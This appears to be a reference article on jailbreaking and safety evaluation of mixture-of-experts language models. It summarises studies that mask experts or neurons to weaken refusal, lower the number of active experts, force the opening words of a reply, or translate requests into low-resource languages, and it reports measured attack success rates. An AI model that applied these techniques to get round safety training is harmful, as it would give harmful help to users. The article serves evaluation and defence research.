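# Adversarial robustness and safety evaluation of mixture-of-experts language models

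## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and how does it learn to refuse?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that generates text using only a small part of its parameters, the numerical values learned in training, for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Most of the parameters are in parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small learned component called the router selects a few experts to process each token. A dense model, the older and simpler design, uses all its parameters for every token. Developers use the mixture-of-experts design because it lets them make a model many times larger while keeping the computation per token roughly constant.

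The idea is older than language models. In work published in 1992, Hampshire and Waibel trained six small networks to recognise speech sounds from six Japanese speakers. Five speakers each got their own network, and the system handled the sixth by blending other speakers' networks. In January 2017, researchers at Google Brain published the modern version, in which most experts are inactive for a given input. In December 2023, the French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B for anyone to download. This language model has eight experts per layer, with two active at a time.

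Developers also train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or cyberattacks. Adversarial robustness is how well that training holds up when someone tries to defeat it. *GateBreaker*, by Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, points out that most of what researchers know about it comes from dense models. How far that knowledge applies to mixture-of-experts models depends on what the router and the experts do inside a layer.

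### Inside one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect a nearby "river". The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing that vector.

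A mixture-of-experts model replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with several smaller ones, called experts. Each expert expands a token's vector into a longer one, applies a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the expert's neurons. The rest of the layer is unchanged, including attention, which still acts on every token.

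The router is usually a single matrix. Multiplying the token's vector by that matrix gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the k highest scores, which is top-k routing, and turns them into weights with the softmax function: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output of the layer is then

y = Σ gᵢ · fᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts,

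where x is the token's vector, fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight.

Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and suppose that the router scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for some token. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27:

y = 0.73 · f₁(x) + 0.27 · f₂(x)

Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing. Some implementations apply the softmax to all four scores before selecting the top two. The two selected weights are then 0.61 and 0.22, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.73 and 0.27 again.

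Each layer that has experts has its own router, and routing happens in every such layer for every token, including the tokens the model generates. A token's route is the series of choices the routers make for it. For a 50-token question, a model with 40 such layers makes 2,000 routing decisions before it begins to answer.

### Taking an expert away

Suppose now that a researcher removes expert 1 from the example. The two highest remaining scores are 1.0 and 0.5, with exponentials 2.72 and 1.65, and the weights become 0.62 and 0.38:

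y = 0.62 · f₂(x) + 0.38 · f₃(x)

In masking, researchers prevent chosen experts or neurons from contributing and watch what changes. *SAFEX* (2025), by a team from Shenzhen University and ByteDance, uses masking to test safety by disabling particular experts and measuring how often the model still refuses harmful requests. If refusals drop markedly, the disabled experts count as safety-critical.

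Removing expert 1 took away its contribution, but it also more than doubled the weight of expert 2 and brought in expert 3, so a change in the model's answers could come from any of these. A milder form of masking leaves the router's choice alone and sets the expert's output to zero. The layer then produces 0.27 · f₂(x), and no other expert is added. Wu and colleagues silence individual neurons within an expert, which also leaves the routing in that layer unchanged. Two studies that mask the same expert can therefore measure different things. In either case, it is useful to compare the result with a model that has lost an equal number of other experts, because almost any damage will alter some answers.

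### Load balancing

Left to itself, the training of a router tends to go wrong. An expert that is slightly better at the start receives more tokens, learns more from them, and so becomes better still, while neglected experts hardly learn at all. There is a hardware cost too. Experts often sit on different chips, and a layer cannot finish until its busiest expert has finished. (Some systems cap the number of tokens that one expert may take from a batch.)

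Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use. A common form multiplies each expert's share of tokens by its share of routing weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if they are used evenly, since each product is 1/4 × 1/4, and 4 if one expert receives all the tokens and routing weight. Training aims to reduce this penalty along with the model's prediction errors.

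The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced another method, which adds a bias to an underused expert's score when the layer picks its top k experts, but not when it computes their weights. In the example, a bias of 0.6 would raise expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.1, just above expert 2's. The layer would then use experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.82 and 0.18 computed from their original scores.

Load balancing is one reason why the word "expert" misleads readers, who often imagine specialists in subjects such as medicine or law. A medical specialist would be overloaded by a batch of medical text and idle during a batch of computer code, and the penalty discourages such uneven use. DeepSeek's researchers found that spreading use evenly also led experts to duplicate one another's basic skills, such as English grammar. The router also chooses experts afresh for each token in each layer, so no single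 expert answers a question, although heise online's *Mistral 3*, a news report on a model family, describes "the respective expert in the field" as doing so.

The penalty applies to averages over a batch of mixed text, and harmful requests are a tiny part of ordinary text, so an expert could handle its fair share of tokens overall and still be active far more often than other experts on harmful requests. *SAFEX* fed harmful requests to several models and counted how often each expert was active. Activity was strongly concentrated on certain experts in a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, but closer to even in Mixtral. These counts do not show what an expert contributes, and an expert that is often active on harmful requests may be equally active on harmless ones.

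### Routed, shared and grouped experts

Wu and colleagues sort current models into three designs. In a purely routed model, like the one in the worked example, an expert runs only if the router selects it.

Other models add one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. DeepSeek proposed them to address the duplication problem. The shared experts can hold the skills that all text requires, leaving the routed experts to learn less common ones. No prompt can make a token skip a shared expert, so routing cannot bypass any part of refusal that depends on one, though someone who can edit the model knows where to find that part.

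A grouped model divides its routed experts into groups and selects from each group, which spreads the work evenly over the hardware. Huawei's Pangu-MoE uses this design. Suppose the four experts in the example were split into two groups, with experts 1 and 2 in one group and 3 and 4 in the other. If the layer took one expert from each group, it would use experts 1 and 3 and skip expert 2, even though expert 2 has the second-highest score. The same scores can therefore produce different routes in different designs, so a finding about one design may not hold for another.

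Each of these models has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for one token. According to Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* (October 2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, a German-language article that draws on the technical description published with the model, gives about 52 billion active parameters and reports that each step uses four of 128 experts plus one shared expert. Mistral AI also lists 128 experts with four active for the smaller Mistral Small 4. The table compares both models with the company's previous generation, whose figures come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025).

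| Model | Design | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B (December 2025) | Dense | 14 billion | 14 billion | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Mixture of experts | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 (March 2026) | Mixture of experts | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Mixture of experts with a shared expert | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 4.7% |

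Anyone comparing a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one has to decide whether to match them on computation per token or on total parameters. Mistral Small 4 does about as much computation per token as a dense model with 6 billion parameters, but it stores twenty times as many parameters.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage rewards only plausible continuations. A model trained on accounts of how frauds work can continue such an account and has no particular tendency to refuse.

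The model learns to refuse in a later stage, called safety training. Developers show it harmful requests and the kind of reply they want, often a short refusal. They also collect pairs of replies to the same request, with a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a second model that scores replies, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. In direct preference optimisation, they skip the scoring model and train the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. Developers also use red teams, which are people or programs that try to provoke harmful answers, and train the model against the failures they find.

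After enough of this training, the model becomes very likely to begin its response with a refusal when a request resembles the harmful examples. This tendency is stored in the same attention, router and expert parameters that the model uses for everything else, and there is usually no separate list of forbidden topics.

Wu and colleagues compare the result of safety training to a gatekeeper. They think the training makes small, local adjustments but leaves the model able to produce harmful text, so it will answer harmful requests if the gatekeeper fails. They offer this as an intuition, but it fits the evidence from dense models, where clever prompts, edits to the model and brief further training have all brought harmful answers back. A small edit could hardly restore knowledge that training had erased. Their view also implies that, before safety training, a mixture-of-experts model is as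 inclined to produce harmful text as a dense one, since the architecture changes where the computation happens and not what the model learns to do. Any difference in robustness would have to come from how the effects of safety training are distributed across the model's parts.

### Jailbreaks, refusal rate and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It changes the request's presentation but not its substance. For its comparisons, *SAFEX* pairs plainly worded harmful requests with disguised versions, made by means such as paraphrasing or changing the context. Because both versions of a request have the same topic, a difference in the model's behaviour is easier to attribute to the disguise.

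Researchers summarise the outcome in two figures, both of them shares of the harmful requests in the test:

refusal rate = requests refused ÷ harmful requests sent

attack success rate = answers judged harmful ÷ harmful requests sent

A model's refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 70, gives harmful answers to 20, and responds to the other 10 with something vague, mistaken or unintelligible. Its refusal rate is 70% and its attack success rate is 20%. This distinction matters especially in masking experiments, because a model with masked experts may produce nonsense, which lowers its refusal rate without helping anyone. A study that reports only the drop in refusals does not show how many of the new answers were harmful. Both rates also depend on the set of requests and on the judge, which is the model, rule or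 person that decides what counts as harmful.

Mistral AI's release announcement, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, reports that the model has an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cybersecurity requests from three public test sets. In the same comparison, open models from other developers range from 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 94% for Kimi K3. Mistral AI made these measurements itself, and they cover only cybersecurity. They also have to be read together with the rate of over-refusal, which is how often a model declines harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Mistral AI states that its model handles legitimate defensive work without unnecessary refusals, but the 96.6% figure does not measure this.

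### Who can reach the inside of a model

An attack result is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacker had. With white-box access, an attacker can read or change a model's weights (its parameters) and its internal activations, the values it computes while processing text. Masking an expert requires white-box access. An attacker with input-only access can send text to the model but cannot read or change its internals.

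Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has white-box access. When a model runs only on the provider's servers, customers normally have input-only access, whatever the architecture, and see the reply but not the routing that produced it.

Mistral Large 4 went from a hosted preview to open weights within a month. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, dated 6 October 2026, offered a preview through the company's own interface and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the weights were released on 29 October. The downloadable version had three more weeks of training, so results from testing the preview may not fully apply to it. White-box access to a model this size also takes substantial hardware, and news.at notes that all the examples in the accompanying documentation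 use eight graphics processors.

Publishing a model's weights is also hard to reverse. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists a deprecation date of 31 October 2026 for the model and directs users to Large 4. A provider can replace a hosted model this way when someone finds a weakness, but copies of Large 3 that people have already downloaded will keep the safety training they had in December 2025.

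White-box attacks can also apply to hosted models, though in fewer circumstances. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who either runs the model themselves with malicious intent or has gained access to the system that serves it, for instance as an insider or through a compromised supplier. This attacker cannot retrain the model but can observe and alter its activations while it runs, which an ordinary customer of a hosted service cannot do.

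### Why some routes might be safer than others

When a mixture-of-experts model trains on a token, the updates go to the experts that processed it, as well as to attention, the router and any shared expert. The other experts learn nothing from that token directly. If the examples used in safety training mostly pass through certain experts, the rest receive little of that training, and the model might be less likely to refuse a harmful request that is routed through them.

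Wu and colleagues hypothesize that harmful prompts may escape the safety mechanisms if they reach poorly aligned experts. *SAFEX* goes further and describes safety training designed for dense models as ill-suited to mixture-of-experts models. Neither claim follows from the architecture alone.

Safety training may not need to cover every combination of experts. Choosing four experts out of 128 allows 10,668,000 combinations in a single layer, more than any set of training examples could cover, but the layer adds up its experts' outputs, so what an expert learns in one combination can carry over to others. Load balancing, if developers keep it on during safety training, spreads the examples across more experts. Attention helps process every token, so if refusal depends mainly on attention or on shared experts, the choice of route may make little difference. Safety training also appears to make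 local adjustments in dense models, so finding that refusal depends on a small part of a mixture-of-experts model would not by itself distinguish it from a dense one.

The hypothesis also combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that some experts contribute more to refusal than others, which masking can test. The second is that a person can word a harmful request so that the model sends it along a poorly trained route. Masking cannot show this, because an expert that matters a great deal to refusal might still help process every harmful request, however it is disguised. In that case, only someone able to alter the running model could exploit its dependence on that expert.

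## How is the safety of such a model tested?

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that most safety tests follow. Researchers choose harmful requests, sometimes rewrite them with a jailbreak, then collect and score the model's answers. The same procedure works for dense and mixture-of-experts models, but a mixture-of-experts model has settings that a dense one lacks, such as the number of experts per token, which can change the result.

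### Choosing the requests

AdvBench, the oldest of the four most widely used public test sets, appeared in 2023. A language model wrote its 520 requests, and the set is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so a model's behaviour on that topic alone can change its total score by almost five percentage points.

*HarmBench* (2024) is a set of 510 requests meant to make attacks comparable, and its release included results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the requests come in four kinds: standard requests, contextual ones that place a harmful aim in a realistic setting, requests about copyrighted text, and requests that include images. Many studies use only the standard requests, so they test less than the full benchmark covers.

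Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. They kept a request only if leading models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. This makes answers easy to check and safe to publish, but it also means the set cannot test whether a model reveals knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

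JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories. It adds 100 harmless requests on similar topics, so the same test can measure over-refusal.

All four were still in use in 2026. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) combined 159 standard HarmBench requests with all of StrongREJECT and drew on AdvBench for a final check. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid duplicates. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) examined JailbreakBench's judge. Some newer tests use none of them. For example, the safety index that *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced in December combines five other evaluations. New requests are useful because developers have had years to train on the old ones, and a model may refuse a familiar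 request more reliably than a new one.

### Disguising the requests and collecting answers

Testers next choose whether to send the requests plainly or use a technique meant to prevent refusals. Potraghloo and colleagues tried both on Qwen1.5-MoE, a small mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. The attack success rate was 7.6% with plain requests, 46.6% when they added text telling the model not to refuse, and 79.9% when they dictated the opening words of the answer. The model, requests and judge were the same throughout, so an attack success rate means little unless readers know which technique was used.

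Test results also depend on how the model generates its answers. Chat models usually pick each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put 876 requests to models repeatedly, and 14.3% of the requests fell below its threshold for consistent treatment. For Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, the rate at which outcomes flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

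Many researchers avoid this variation by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. This makes two versions of a model easier to compare. Nguyen and colleagues accept greedy decoding as a control but object to using it alone, because ordinary users run the model with randomness turned on.

### Judging the answers

The simplest automatic judge searches for phrases typical of refusals and counts every answer without one as a successful attack, so it cannot tell a harmful answer from a useless one. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small dense models with an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, a classifier trained on human preferences gave 62.7%, and a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's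 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Souly and colleagues had met the same problem earlier. A published attack claimed 43% success against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when they tried to reproduce it, most answers were vacuous or incoherent. They found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable. Their own judge therefore asks whether the model refused, and then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

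score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

An answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both counts. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human raters on 1,361 answers. On average, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's and HarmBench's judges each overstated it by about 0.01.

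Judges also make the opposite mistake and miss harm in answers that open like a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a refusal because it contains an apology. StrongREJECT's formula has a similar weakness, because a wrong "refused" label sets the score to 0 whatever follows. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found such answers after forcing the first words of a model's reply. For one small dense model, Qwen2.5-3B, an automatic judge labelled 21.1% of answers harmful, while human labelling put the figure at 38.3%. Many of the disputed answers began with a refusal-like preamble, started to comply, and then hit the test's limit of 128 tokens. Part of the gap arose because the judge counted only answers that contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya, who did all the human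 labelling, also counted answers that had clearly begun to deliver it. A longer limit would settle many of these cases.

Mu compared six automatic judges with human labels. On a set of 400 answers, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each one, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT's judge and 88.3% for HarmBench's. JADES's creators had assembled that set, which may have favored it, but JADES also came first on a second set.

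The second set shows that a judge can get the total roughly right while misjudging many answers. It has 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge flagged 85 answers, including only 55 of those 73. It therefore made 48 mistakes, wrongly flagging 30 answers and missing 18. Because these mistakes partly cancel out, the resulting attack success rate is 26%, close to the 22% from the human count.

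### Two judges and a human check

*GateBreaker*, by Wu and colleagues, uses two safety classifiers and a human check. Llama Guard 3 labels each answer, and Qwen3Guard assesses it again to guard against results that depend on weaknesses in the first classifier. A person rules out gibberish, because masking can make a model produce nonsense and a classifier may react to alarming words in it.

A second judge reduces errors only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. Both judges here are language models trained to classify text by safety, so both may count an unsafe answer as a successful attack even if it is useless to the person who asked. The attack success rate also depends on how disagreements are resolved. If one judge flags 30 of 100 answers, the other flags 28, and both flag the same 22, the rate is 22% when both must agree and 36% when either is enough.

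People who check answers may see what they expect, so Potraghloo and colleagues had two annotators label 587 answers without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. The annotators agreed on 97.3% of them.

### How precise is the rate?

Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 200 requests, an attack success rate of 10%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, estimates the range:

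(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.10, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The expression comes to (0.1096 ± 0.0427) ÷ 1.0192, or about 7% to 15%. A second model with a rate of 13% on the same test might be no worse than the first. The interval is valid only if the requests are independent, so it is too narrow for a set with many near-duplicates.

Researchers can compare two versions of a model more precisely by checking their answers request by request instead of comparing only overall rates. Kaya gave the same 562 requests to Qwen2.5-3B and a compressed copy of it. A judge labeled 18.0% of the original's answers and 24.2% of the copy's as harmful, and the confidence intervals for these rates overlap slightly. The labels differed on 101 requests, of which 68 were harmful only in the compressed copy and 33 only in the original. If compression made harmful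 answers neither more nor less likely, the 101 would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

Individual labels can flip for trivial reasons. Kaya found that even very mild compression changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests but barely changed the overall rate. Potraghloo and colleagues measured this noise in mixture-of-experts models by rerunning the unmodified models with the requests in a different order. The rate changed by at most 2.75 points, which suggests roughly how large a change must be to deserve attention.

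### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.05 and K = 20, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success, so using an average over many requests can mislead. If a model always answers 5% of the requests and never answers the others, its average rate is 5%, but twenty attempts at each request still succeed on only 5% of them.

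Nguyen and colleagues tested this by sending 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a dense model. In their main test, neither keyword matching nor the judge with StrongREJECT's criteria found any successes. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, keyword matching found a success for every request, the stricter judge for half of them, and one researcher's informal reading for about 42%. So the model sometimes answered requests it had first refused. The gap between the judges also grew with the number of attempts, because each extra answer is another chance for a false positive. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will, over 100 independent answers, flag at least one for 63% of requests.

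The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On another dense model, Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeatedly rewriting a request succeeded 64% of the time and a science-fiction framing 32%. The rewriting attack had up to 25 answers to choose from, while the framing had one. When they allowed each attack at most five answers, the framing succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

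### What to record for a mixture-of-experts model

The results of testing a hosted service can depend on more than the model. The provider may use filters that block requests before they reach the model or block its answers afterwards, and the tester may count either as a refusal. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined user would face, but a difference in results between the two groups may come from the filters. In some systems, a token's computation also depends on other users' requests in the same batch.

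For a local test, the report should give the numerical precision of the weights, any experts removed or merged, and k, the number of experts per token. Reasoning settings also matter because some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Potraghloo and colleagues allowed most models 512 tokens but gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, 1,536. If the limit is too low, such a model may run out of tokens before it answers, and the judge may find nothing harmful to count. The report should also state whether the judge reads the reasoning or only the final answer.

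### Running fewer experts

Operators sometimes lower k to save time, since a layer that uses fewer experts reads fewer weights from memory. Potraghloo and colleagues tested how this affects refusal. They kept about two thirds of the usual experts and used the disguise that tells a model not to refuse. The table gives results for the seven models in their main comparison. "Rescaled" means that the model adjusts the chosen experts' weights so that they always add up to the same total.

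| Model | Experts per token | Weights rescaled | Original attack success rate | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

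Only the models that do not rescale became clearly less safe, and two more models of this type that the researchers added later did so only when they lost more experts. In the previous section's example, the router gave the two chosen experts weights of 0.61 and 0.22 before rescaling. If k falls from 2 to 1, a model that rescales raises the remaining weight to 1, while a model that does not rescale leaves it at 0.61. Without rescaling, the total weight therefore drops from 0.83 to 0.61, and the routed experts contribute less to the layer's output.

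Potraghloo and colleagues tested the effect of this loss of weight separately from the effect of losing the experts. Lowering the weight alone raised the attack success rate on all three affected models. Removing experts while restoring the weight raised the rate only on Qwen1.5-MoE. Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on how strongly the routed experts contribute as a group, as well as on which experts take part.

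The judge somewhat overstated the largest effect. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the human annotators measured a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers, and 17.0 when they included partially harmful ones. When the requests were not disguised, the model's rate of harmful answers did not change.

Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that turned harmful with fewer experts, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. When the researchers kept the usual number of experts for the prompt and first token and reduced it only afterward, the rate of harmful answers on each of the three models stayed within a point of the original. A report should therefore say whether a reduced k applied to the prompt, the answer, or both.

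### Quantisation and expert pruning

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory. Studies disagree about its effect on refusal. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto) reports that it consistently degrades safety, based on tests in English, Korean and Arabic. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantised models in which no quantisation method was consistently the safest, and other work in which some models refused more after quantisation.

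Kaya's experiments help to explain the disagreement. When the first words of a harmful reply were forced, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued the reply more often than the original did. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of disguised requests, compared with 45.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change. When Kaya instead altered the weights by the same amount in random patterns, the effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the estimated effect. The outcome thus depended on the particular rounding errors. Another 4-bit format did not change the behaviour of either the Qwen or the Llama model, so results from one 4-bit copy are weak evidence about another.

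All three of Kaya's models are dense. Potraghloo and colleagues report one result for mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE had an attack success rate 8.5 points lower than the original. It also lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts per token, whose attack success rate rose by 18.4 points. Both versions need fewer resources to run than the original, but their attack success rates moved in opposite directions. One model is too few to show whether the router makes quantisation more or less risky.

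Pruning permanently deletes experts. Merging, as *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) describes it, combines several experts into one, often by grouping those with similar outputs and averaging their weights. Developers usually choose what to cut by its effect on ordinary text, so either method could weaken refusal by removing an expert that refusal depends on. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports broadly stable results on "safety, bias and ethics" after pruning, but its three tests concern gender bias, truthfulness and moral judgement. None of them measures whether a model refuses a harmful request, and the paper recommends targeted safety tests before deployment. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Szentmiklossy and colleagues as showing that permanent compression of mixture-of-experts models degrades safety.

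### Over-refusal and general ability

An attack success rate needs a measure of over-refusal beside it, because that measure can change how the result is interpreted. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, complied with fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. XSTest, a common test for over-refusal, includes 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

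Over-refusal alone can mislead in the other direction. When Potraghloo and colleagues lowered k in Qwen1.5-MoE, its refusals of safe requests fell from 24.0% to 18.8%, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator who saw only that figure. Artificial Analysis combines refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones into one score that gives more weight to refusal. A model can't get the best score by refusing everything, but two models with the same score can still fail in different ways, so the separate rates are needed to see how each one fails.

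Evaluations should report general ability alongside both figures, because a broken model can seem safe only because it cannot give a useful answer. Wu and colleagues therefore report accuracy on tests of grammar, inference, common sense and science questions alongside attack success. When Potraghloo and colleagues tried a method that skips experts token by token, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's output became unreliable at the two higher settings, so they left those settings out of their safety results. However, good accuracy does not show that a model still refuses harmful requests. In the experiments with fewer experts per token, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, even in the models that had become much easier to jailbreak.

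## Are mixture-of-experts models easier to jailbreak than dense ones?

Nobody has yet shown that mixture-of-experts models are easier to jailbreak than dense ones. One study made three comparisons. In one, the mixture-of-experts model was much easier to jailbreak than a dense model of similar total size, but the other two showed little difference. None of the three separates the effect of architecture from the effect of how each model was trained.

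### The comparison in *SAFEX*

The large difference comes from *SAFEX*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper. Besides masking experts, *SAFEX* measured how often four mixture-of-experts models and three dense ones refused plain and disguised harmful requests. The table lists each dense model below its mixture-of-experts relative. DeepSeek's model has no dense relative in the study.

| Model | Design | Active parameters | Total parameters | Refusal rate, plain | Refusal rate, jailbreaks | Fall (points) |
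|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 3.3 billion | 30.5 billion | 93.6% | 45.2% | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 92.6% | 64.8% | 27.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Mixture of experts | 2.7 billion | 14.3 billion | 87.4% | 52.0% | 35.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | Dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 88.0% | 54.8% | 33.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture of experts | 12.9 billion | 46.7 billion | 70.8% | 47.0% | 23.8 |
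| Mistral 7B | Dense | 7 billion | 7 billion | 69.8% | 48.4% | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Mixture of experts | 2.8 billion | 16.4 billion | 85.2% | 52.4% | 32.8 |

The two Qwen3 models refused plain requests about equally often, but under jailbreaks the mixture-of-experts model's refusal rate was 19.6 points lower than the dense model's. *SAFEX* concludes that mixture-of-experts models are significantly more susceptible to jailbreaks and attributes this to "positional vulnerability", its term for safety that depends on particular experts.

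The other two pairs give that conclusion little support. Under jailbreaks, the gap was 2.8 points for the Qwen1.5 models and 1.4 for the Mistral models. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test of 500 requests. In a test that size, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, so these two gaps could easily be chance, while the Qwen3 gap could not.

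Refusals fell by an average of 35.1 points for the mixture-of-experts models and 27.5 for the dense ones, but much of that gap comes from the Qwen3 pair. Without it, the averages are 30.7 and 27.3. The dense Qwen1.5-32B also lost more of its refusals than either Mixtral or DeepSeek's model.

These figures also measure refusals rather than harmful answers. A model with 3.3 billion active parameters might misread a disguised request more often than one with 32 billion, and answer a harmless question instead. Such answers would lower its refusal rate, so the Qwen3 gap in harmful answers could be smaller than 19.6 points.

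It is also unclear from the comparison why the jailbreaks worked. The researchers showed separately that disabling a few experts makes the model refuse less often, but a disguised request could still succeed when those experts are active, for the same reasons it succeeds against a dense model. The slides for *MESA*, a 2026 method for spreading safety across more experts, distinguish jailbreak prompts from direct manipulation of the routing and describe the prompts as "similar to dense models". Its developers believe safety in mixture-of-experts models is fragile, but they do not present ordinary jailbreaks as a problem specific to that architecture.

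### What else differs between the models

The two Qwen3 models have similar total parameter counts, but the dense model uses almost ten times as many parameters per token. That difference alone could affect the comparison, because smaller dense models are often easier to jailbreak than larger ones. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of how model size and location affect safety tests, measured attack success rates of 51.2% for the dense Qwen2.5-7B and 12.6% for the dense Qwen2.5-72B. If robustness depends on computation per token, Qwen3-30B-A3B should behave like a small dense model. It would then look weak next to a 32-billion-parameter dense model regardless of its routing.

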